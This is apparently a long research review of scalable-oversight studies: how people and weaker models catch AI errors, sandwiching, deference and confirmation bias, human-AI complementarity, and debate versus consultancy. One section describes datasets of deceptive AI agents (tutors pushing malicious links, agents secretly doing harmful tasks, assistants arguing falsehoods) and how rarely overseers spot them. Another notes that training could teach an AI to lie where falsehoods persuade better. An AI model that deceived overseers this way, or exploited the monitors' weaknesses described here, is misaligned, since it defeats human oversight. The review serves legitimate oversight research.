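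epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to fix the problem properly, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The summary does not include how often physicians needlessly corrected sound drafts, so d-prime cannot be calculated.

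Physicians did much better with a fabrication that contradicted what they knew about the patient. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft note recording a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false entry, and only the least experienced left it in. That was the only fabrication in 50 drafts, so we can't estimate from it how often physicians catch such errors.

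Public defenders in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) similarly said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described AI research tools that cited real cases for principles the cases did not contain. A quick search can show that a case doesn't exist, but a lawyer has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the principle it's cited for.

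Easy checks catch errors only if someone does them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings that contained made-up citations, and the number was growing each year. Many of the people who filed them may never have checked the citations, so the filings don't measure how well lawyers can detect false ones. Software could do some of this checking, but GPT-5 struggled with the subtler errors. It caught 84.4% of the errors planted in a set of excerpts, but its F1 score of 55% implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct.

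### Do better models make errors harder to find?

If AI answers sound more convincing with each generation, people might get worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found almost the same AUC for all three models, but GPT-4o answered different questions from the other two, and all three are now old. The newer human studies used different tasks and checkers, so their results can't show a trend either. Finding one would require giving people weaker and stronger models' answers to the same questions, which none of these studies did.

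The closest evidence comes from AI checkers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that answered problems with 15 models that checked the answers. As the answering models improved, the checkers accepted a larger share of their correct answers but caught a smaller share of their wrong ones. Stronger models made fewer surface-level errors, so more of their remaining mistakes were in the reasoning. The checkers may have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but they would also have accepted more of both if they had simply become readier to accept any answer.

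People may well follow the same pattern, since they also rely on surface cues. But checkers who can work out the answer themselves should be less affected, because they can compare results however fluent the explanation is. Current models can do this in some fields. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of planted errors in medical physics calculations, with a false-alarm rate of at most 4% (a d-prime of about 3.6 or more). Most of the planted errors were large, so subtler ones might be harder to catch.

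Better models also make errors rarer, so a larger share of a checker's flags will be false. In the teaching experts' experiment, a quarter of the scores were wrong. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores, so about 59% of their flags were correct. At the same rates, 19% of their flags would be correct if only 5% of the scores were wrong, and about 4% would be if 1% were wrong. In the medical physics case, if one calculation in 100 were wrong, a model that caught 96.7% of errors and wrongly flagged 4% of correct calculations would be right in only about one flag in five.

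## What did the sandwiching experiments show?

In Ajeya Cotra's original 2021 proposal for sandwiching, non-experts could question or even retrain the AI, but got no help from the experts who would later grade the results. A method that lets non-experts know when they have succeeded without expert help might also work on AI systems whose outputs no expert can grade.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified sandwiching experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could only chat with the model, an assistant from Anthropic, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The tasks were MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions at levels from high school to professional, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, while the model was given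 the full text.

Five people worked on each task. The researchers left out the best performer in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because the design needs people who are weaker than the model. The other four averaged:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
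| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both MMLU and QuALITY, people using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. Their confidence when using the model also roughly matched their accuracy. They were 80% confident and right 75% of the time on MMLU, and 75% confident and right 77% of the time on QuALITY.

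Their confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were wrong. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, and 81% of those answers were right, so 16 of the 22 wrong answers came with maximum confidence. On QuALITY, about 11 of 14 did. Combining the votes exaggerates people's certainty because it multiplies their probabilities together, but Bowman and colleagues also saw individuals accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

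The experiment was easier than real oversight because people saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how far to trust the model. Someone overseeing a system whose answers nobody can check would not get this feedback.

Researchers still use the sandwiching design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model towards what they want, and an expert who took no part judges how close the result comes. Like the earlier experiment, the study measures the quality of the final result, which can improve without anyone getting better at spotting the model's errors.

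### Deferring can produce the same gain

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) analyzed the transcripts of those conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, although they might have led to better ones if questioning the model had exposed its mistakes. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

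Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answering MMLU questions often relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The transcripts don't prove this, because people probably talk longer about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong however useful the conversation is. But this strategy alone would produce a gain of about the size observed.

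Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. For the MMLU group this was 57.2%, which makes k about 43%. Now let the person answer those 43% and copy the model on everything else. If the model's accuracy m is also 57.2% on the questions they don't know, then:

Team accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

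The real teams scored 75%. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the model may do worse on questions that people also find hard, and better if people prompt it well. Still, two sources that are each right 57% of the time can reach 76% together without anyone assessing the model's output.

This person would appear to have some skill at catching errors, because they would reject 43% of the model's wrong answers and none of its right ones. But that apparent skill comes entirely from what they knew beforehand, and they accept every error on the questions they can't answer themselves.

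The team's advantage over the model alone is k × (1 − m), which shrinks as models improve and questions get harder. It is 18 points in this example, but it would be 4 points with a model that is right 90% of the time, and 1 point if the person also knew only 10% of the answers. The rule therefore adds almost nothing when the person knows almost none of the answers, which is when oversight matters most.

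The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below what people achieved. With only four people, the gap could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that people could check the model's answers against the story. They asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer, or searched the story for a name it had mentioned, and saw whether the text matched what the model had said.

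### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues wanted to test people who knew little about the subject, so they wrote two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, described in the longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four questions alone and then again after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers had collected the model's own answers beforehand, and three of the four were right. They told participants that the model was right most of the time.

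People scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, which is less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. Each person had one question that the model got wrong, 192 in all, and people answered 72 of these correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they also went against the model on about 103 of the 576 questions it got right.

In total, people went against the model on about 23% of questions, close to the 25% it got wrong, but only about four in ten of those disagreements were over wrong answers. Choosing the same number of questions at random would have caught about 44 wrong answers instead of 72, so people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a d-prime of about 0.6. This slightly overstates their ability, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people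 caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

Seven minutes a question may not have been long enough, and people had no other source to consult. The main experiment eased both limits. In it, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they first estimated which option was right, then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

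GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who saw the list of suggestions ended up with 73% correct and people who didn't with 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. In their written explanations, people often treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

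Finding no objection to an answer is some evidence that it is right. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they learned more, whatever they believed at the start. The participants gained confidence, so they must have overestimated how well what they found supported those answers. It is less certain that seeing GPT-4's answer first caused this, because there were only twelve wrong answers, and for some of them the sources a layperson finds first may be misleading.

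A small comparison group suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer didn't help much. Ten people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. But Recchia and colleagues did not assign this group at random, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered scores.

The research helped people a little in telling GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. They moved towards its answer in both cases, but less when it was wrong. Among those without the list, the odds they gave its answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. This ability was too weak for them to gain by overruling GPT-4.

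### Help that works when the AI is right

These experiments covered a few subjects. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, long stories, puzzles and records of deceptive AI behaviour. About 420 people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The people could search the web and use AI tools, but couldn't rely on AI alone.

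In Xu and colleagues' tests, excluding one set that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The majority answer was right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so someone who always knew which to believe could have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried to reach that figure by giving people the items the model was unsure about, but got 69.3%. The model's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to show where people were needed, and the study was too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain from no gain.

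They then looked at 122 items on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each:

| | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| People without this help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points | 5.3 points |

The first gain is statistically clear, but the second could be chance. The two gains differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, so the contrast between them is less certain than it looks. People's responses to the AI's suggestions also support the contrast, though. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 29% of the time.

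Overall, the help raised people's accuracy on these items from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%, so it succeeded by the measure of team accuracy. But most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with some of the same researchers, found a starker version of this. It gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. With the kinds of help it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose.

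### Spotting deceptive AI behaviour

Three of Xu and colleagues' datasets come closest to the task an overseer would face. In these, people read a record of an AI assistant at work and said whether its behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a friendly AI tutor tries to get the user to click a link, run some code or find a researcher's email address. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does office work and may also carry out a harmful task. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for false answers to factual questions.

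About two thirds of the records in each set were deceptive, so a coin flip would score 50% but calling everything suspicious would score more:

| | Score for calling everything suspicious | Score for flagging the true share at random | One person | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 54% | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 56% | 44% | 42% | 58% |
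| Web of Lies | 67% | 56% | 73% | 73% | 82% |

The first two columns use the full sets and the others use 60 to 64 records from each set, so small differences mean little. People scored far higher on Hidden Agenda than they could have without looking at the records, but on Web of Lies they scored only a little above what they would have scored by calling every record suspicious.

Their 44% accuracy on SHADE-Arena, though below the 50% expected from coin flips, doesn't show that they flagged non-deceptive records more readily than deceptive ones. Two thirds of the records were deceptive, so anyone reluctant to call an assistant suspicious would score badly. A person who flagged 32% of the records at random would get 44%. So would someone who caught 21% of the deceptive records and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, which is a d-prime of about 0.5.

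The labels also made this set harder. A record counted as deceptive only if the agent completed its harmful task, so if an agent tried and failed, a person who noticed the attempt and called the record deceptive would be marked wrong. Hidden Agenda may have been too easy, because the researchers made its innocent records by cutting real conversations short and having another model write the rest, which could have left differences unrelated to deception.

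People and the AI missed different things. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when the tutor was leading up to a request for someone's email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed suspicious links. Combining the two should therefore help, but GPT-5-mini's confidence couldn't be used to choose which verdicts to pass to people, because its AUC on these three sets was about 0.5, no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each item into smaller questions, ask people for help with those it was unsure of, and combine the results. This helped with questions that involve looking up several facts, but on the deceptive records it got all 17 of the least confident items wrong. In one of the records, a tutor was steering the user towards a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether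 the tutor was being deceptive.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

An AI's help can work better when it leaves out the AI's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people marked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker did the same task by searching the web, choosing quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote.

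On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, however, people were more accurate. The majority's answer was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The same method had gained Xu and colleagues almost nothing. It worked here because the AI's confidence was a useful sign of whether it was right, and people were better where that confidence was low.

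Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output for these sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts along with the evidence did very well when it was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Only one version raised overall accuracy significantly, and it showed the search results and chosen quotations with no reasoning and no verdict:

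| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| People shown the evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A quotation from a website can be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and someone who hasn't seen that conclusion has to reach their own. The tasks differ, but this may also explain why searching for quotations seemed to help on QuALITY while 20 minutes of research after reading GPT-4's answer did not.

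Letting people with this evidence decide the doubtful sentences brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since many of the same people had done earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided people had improved so much that the combined accuracy reached 90.3%. By then the evidence made no detectable difference, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. This suggests that an overseer's need for help can change within a few rounds of the same task.

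### Keeping the two judgements separate

Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One remedy is to collect the person's judgement before they see the AI's. In the 20-minute experiment, people without AI were right 73% of the time and GPT-4 75%. If their errors had been unrelated, the two would have agreed on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers would have been right. Agreement would therefore have helped identify correct answers, but people who read GPT-4's answer first could no longer give an independent judgement to compare with it.

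*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure built on this idea. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. The researchers simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 judgements from ten earlier datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The procedure did better than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

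They blame the weakness of advice partly on people's inability to tell good advice from bad. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. How often people go against an AI that is wrong, and one that is right, gives a rough comparison across these experiments:

| | Went against the AI when it was wrong | Went against the AI when it was right | d-prime |
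|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with GPT-3.5 | 38% | 18% | 0.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, shown two likeliest answers | 39% | 23% | 0.5 |
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 62% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Jain and colleagues, shown evidence | 64% | 21% | 1.2 |
| Berger and colleagues, after disagreeing at first | 80% | 66% | 0.4 |

People in the first two rows mostly followed the AI and those in the last row mostly ignored it, but all three groups were about equally poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Fact-checkers who could look things up and never saw the AI's verdict did best, though their task may also have been easier.

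Better discrimination does not seem to be the main reason the separate judgements worked, either. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, a d-prime of about 0.5, which is hardly better than that of people taking advice. But the second person had no earlier answer to defend and so sided with the AI far more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. In every 34 disagreements, the AI was right in about 21. People taking advice ended up right in 17 or 18 and the second person in about 21, which is no more than they would have got by always believing the AI.

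The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also misses errors that the AI and the first person share, because nobody reviews those cases again. The averages that Berger and colleagues report imply that such errors made up roughly 10% of all cases.

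## Does debate help judges tell the cases apart?

The procedure that Berger and colleagues tested misses any error the AI and the first person share, because nobody argues against an answer they both accept. In debate, a second AI system always argues the other side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped it would reward AI systems for telling the truth, provided that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

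Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates about the science-fiction stories in QuALITY, the reading test from the first sandwiching experiment. Each debate started with a question and two answers, one right and one tempting but wrong. Two debaters who had read the story defended one answer each, assigned at random. The judge, who could not read the story, began by giving each answer a probability. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and both debaters took turns. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The judge decided when to stop, and earned this score:

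Judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Before any penalty for length, giving 80% to the right answer scores −0.32 and to the wrong one −2.32, so judges do best by stating what they believe. The debaters' scores depended only on the probability the judge gave to their own answer, so debaters gained by persuading the judge whether or not they were right.

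Judges in this design gain nothing by deferring to the AI. It may be right 90% of the time, but here it argues for both answers, so its track record doesn't help them pick one. Judges also have to reject exactly one answer per debate, so they can't misjudge how many are wrong. Debates therefore provide no evidence about rate matching, but they measure discrimination directly, because the judge's accuracy is also the AUC, as in the side-by-side Turing tests.

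### Experiments with human judges

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick out short passages as evidence. The 194 crowdworkers who judged the answers had 90 seconds with the full story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the selected passages. Adding the arguments to the passages did not help.

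The arguments may have failed because neither side answered the other. The same group tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also picked better judges, the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgement. When judges didn't abstain, they were right 78% of the time with both rounds of arguments and 81% with only the story and the selected passages, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, accuracy was 83% with or without the arguments.

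Michael and colleagues got a better result by not letting judges read the story and by using skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. In consultancy, where a single debater argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, they were right in 74% of 96 sessions. When GPT-4 replaced the humans who argued, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was worse than humans at deceiving judges. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4 and 60% if the consultant was human. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right 74% of the time.

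In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models helped human judges choose the right answer. GPT-4-Turbo drafted each argument 16 times, and the researchers used the draft that another model rated most persuasive. The judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The researchers had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best, so the judges were not typical members of the public.

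In all these experiments, judges started with no opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on COVID-19 claims, which people often already have opinions about. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

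| | Before or without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 81% | not tested | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

The figures in the first column are not comparable, because Parrish and colleagues let judges read part of the story. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without arguments, but in 91% of debates the judge started with probabilities between 45% and 55%, which is close to guessing.

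GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo date from 2023. Better debaters might change these results in either direction, since they would also argue better for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges. As debaters became more persuasive, the side with the right answer gained more than the other, and judges became more accurate. Judges became less accurate when consultants became more persuasive. The results with human judges fit this pattern. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy.

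### Do judges know which of their verdicts to trust?

Khan and colleagues' judges could partly tell when their verdicts were likely to be wrong. That ability would help an overseer choose which cases to send elsewhere. The judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Assuming 88% overall accuracy, about 77% of the other verdicts were right, so the third of verdicts that judges were least sure of contained roughly two thirds of all the errors. The judges were somewhat underconfident in debates, but better calibrated than in consultancies.

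Michael and colleagues' judges were less reliable at high confidence. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Their average calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 11 percentage points in human debates and 16 or 17 in the other three settings. In those three settings, 74% to 80% of the verdicts were right, but the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% immediately, because the penalties for long sessions and confident mistakes outweighed the gains from correct verdicts.

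### What do quotations and rebuttals contribute?

In most of these experiments, the debaters' advantage was that they had the text and the judge did not. A debater could describe the text honestly or make up a different story. To prevent fabrication, software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text exactly, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations.

They also tested debate without the tool, though only with AI judges. Judges did worst when debaters could use only arguments, better when they could use both arguments and quotations, and best when they could use only quotations. So allowing free-form arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. This agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which selected passages helped people and arguments added nothing. It also agrees with the fact-checking results in the previous section,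 where people did best when they saw evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

A real quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the line that matters. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Debate has a clear advantage here because the opponent has a strong incentive to supply the missing line. Even so, in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence. The judges didn't need much of the text, though. Human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and human consultancies revealed 5.8%.

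Rebuttals seem to matter less than the name "debate" suggests. The rise from 74% to 84% looks like better discrimination, but the two tasks differ. A judge in a debate compares a right argument with a wrong one, while a judge in a consultancy has to accept or reject one argument on its own, which is harder. The d-prime puts them on the same scale. Judges rejected 60% of the human consultants who had the wrong answer. If half the sessions were of that kind, the overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 12% of those who had the right one:

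d-prime = z(0.60) − z(0.12) = 0.25 + 1.18 ≈ 1.43

AUC = Φ(1.43 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.84

That is the AUC of the debates. Judges would therefore be expected to reach 84% just by reading an honest and a dishonest consultant side by side, even if neither answered the other. The same calculation for Khan and colleagues' results gives an AUC of at least 0.86 for consultancy, against 0.88 for debate. These are rough estimates from small samples, and they assume the bell curves of signal detection theory. Judges who hear both sides do make fewer mistakes, but much of the gain may come from having two cases to compare.

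Experiments with AI judges had similar results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't help AI judges, and that human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. However, Michael and colleagues attributed a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates to judges stopping after one round, before anyone could expose a lie.

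An opponent may matter more in training than in the debate itself. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained language models by having them debate copies of themselves. They compared these models with "double consultancy", in which two consultants argue for opposite answers and ignore each other. When each side gets only one turn, the judge sees the same format in both cases. Judges were still more accurate with the models trained to debate, which had apparently learned to make more informative arguments.

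### When the judge can see everything

Future AI systems will probably know things their overseers don't, but they may also reason better about information both can see. Quotations can't settle a disagreement about reasoning, so a result from reading tests may not apply to such disagreements.

Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and weaker AI models as judges. On the reading questions, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than without the text, but none did better than when given the text. On questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but little or no better than when answering alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debates than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge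 did worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepares models to answer questions and not to judge debates, so human judges might benefit more from debates.

Newer models have done better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. One AI proposes a solution and defends it. A critic then says whether it agrees, so neither has to argue against its own assessment. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

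They compared this with open consultancy, where the AI picks its own answer and there is no critic. Their measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, which gives little credit to a judge that approves everything:

| AI proposing the solution | Judge | Problems each can solve | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |
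| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more cautious. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. The programmers who missed faulty assertions in an earlier experiment had to think of such cases themselves.

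Elasky and colleagues attribute the two failures to two missing conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the failing pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less when there was a critic: gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the others had said. It's unclear which condition matters more, because the experiment had five pairs and both conditions failed together. As before, rebuttals added nothing to the benefit of a single critique.

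I expect the second condition to be harder for people. A person can run a program on an input that supposedly breaks it, but a layperson reading two confident arguments about contract law may have no way to check either.

### Which baseline should debate have to beat?

With human judges, debate has most clearly outperformed consultancy when the consultant is wrong half the time, but a real adviser would not be designed that way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, and in practice the model chooses which answer to defend. The practical question is whether debate improves on this arrangement, called open consultancy.

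Kenton and colleagues compared the two by re-sorting their transcripts according to which answer the AI would have chosen. The AI would have been right on 88% of the reading questions. In open consultancy, judges found the AI about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so their d-prime was near zero. In open debate, where one debater defends the AI's choice and the other attacks it, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. When an AI is right 88% of the time, rejecting one more percentage point of its right answers lowers overall accuracy as much as catching about seven more points of its wrong answers raises it. Open consultancy therefore had higher overall accuracy on the reading questions, even though its judges could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

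Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they were "not aware of any publicly reported test" in which an oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. In their own one-turn debates, people scored 73%, while the model alone scored 75%. In the later experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a protocol did beat open consultancy, but the judges were AIs, so it wasn't a test of this kind. The COVID-19 study had human judges and predates the remark.

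Even these comparisons may favor debate. In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposed a baseline in which an AI is trained to choose and defend whichever answer a judge will find most convincing. Recchia and colleagues note that their study and the one by Kenton and colleagues left out that training, and that even this weaker version was hard to beat.

Roger argues that training can extract a reliable answer from an unreliable judge. Suppose true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average, so that the judge's d-prime is 0.20, as in the laboratory studies of lying. This judge would pick the right side in about 56% of debates. But an AI that can't predict which arguments will succeed gets more reward, on average, by always defending the truth. After enough training it would do so every time, and anyone could then accept its answer. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy with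 such training would beat debate on QuALITY.

The argument fails wherever the AI can recognise questions on which a falsehood is more convincing, because training would then teach it to lie on those questions. Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 debate study, replied that this could be common. He said he could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either. Khan wrote that debate helps because the judge can compare the two arguments. Someone who replied to Khan conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AI systems, but said that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

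One of the researchers behind the debate experiments gave a different defence of the even split, arguing that it makes it easier to detect whether a protocol gives the judge any information. When a judge can score 90% just by deferring to the AI, there is little room for that information to raise the score. The researcher also argued that the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, in which the AI's preferred answer is set against its next most likely one. If overseers concentrate on suspected errors, the researcher added, the odds that an answer is right would move back towards even anyway.

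Both sides are partly right, because debate can help judges tell right answers from wrong ones and still leave them less accurate than if they accepted every answer. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and a judge picks the right side of a debate 88% of the time, like those in Khan and colleagues' study. The judge would reject 88 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 108 of the 900 right ones. Following the judge's verdicts would give 88% accuracy, compared with 90% from accepting every answer.

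Suppose the judge overrules the AI only when at least 75% confident. If the judge's confidence tracks accuracy as it did in that study, it would overrule about 61 wrong answers and 35 right ones, and accuracy would rise to 92.6%. That is less than three points better than always deferring to the AI, and the gain depends on the judge knowing which of its verdicts to trust. The real gain could be smaller. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned one, probably because the questions an AI gets wrong are harder than average.

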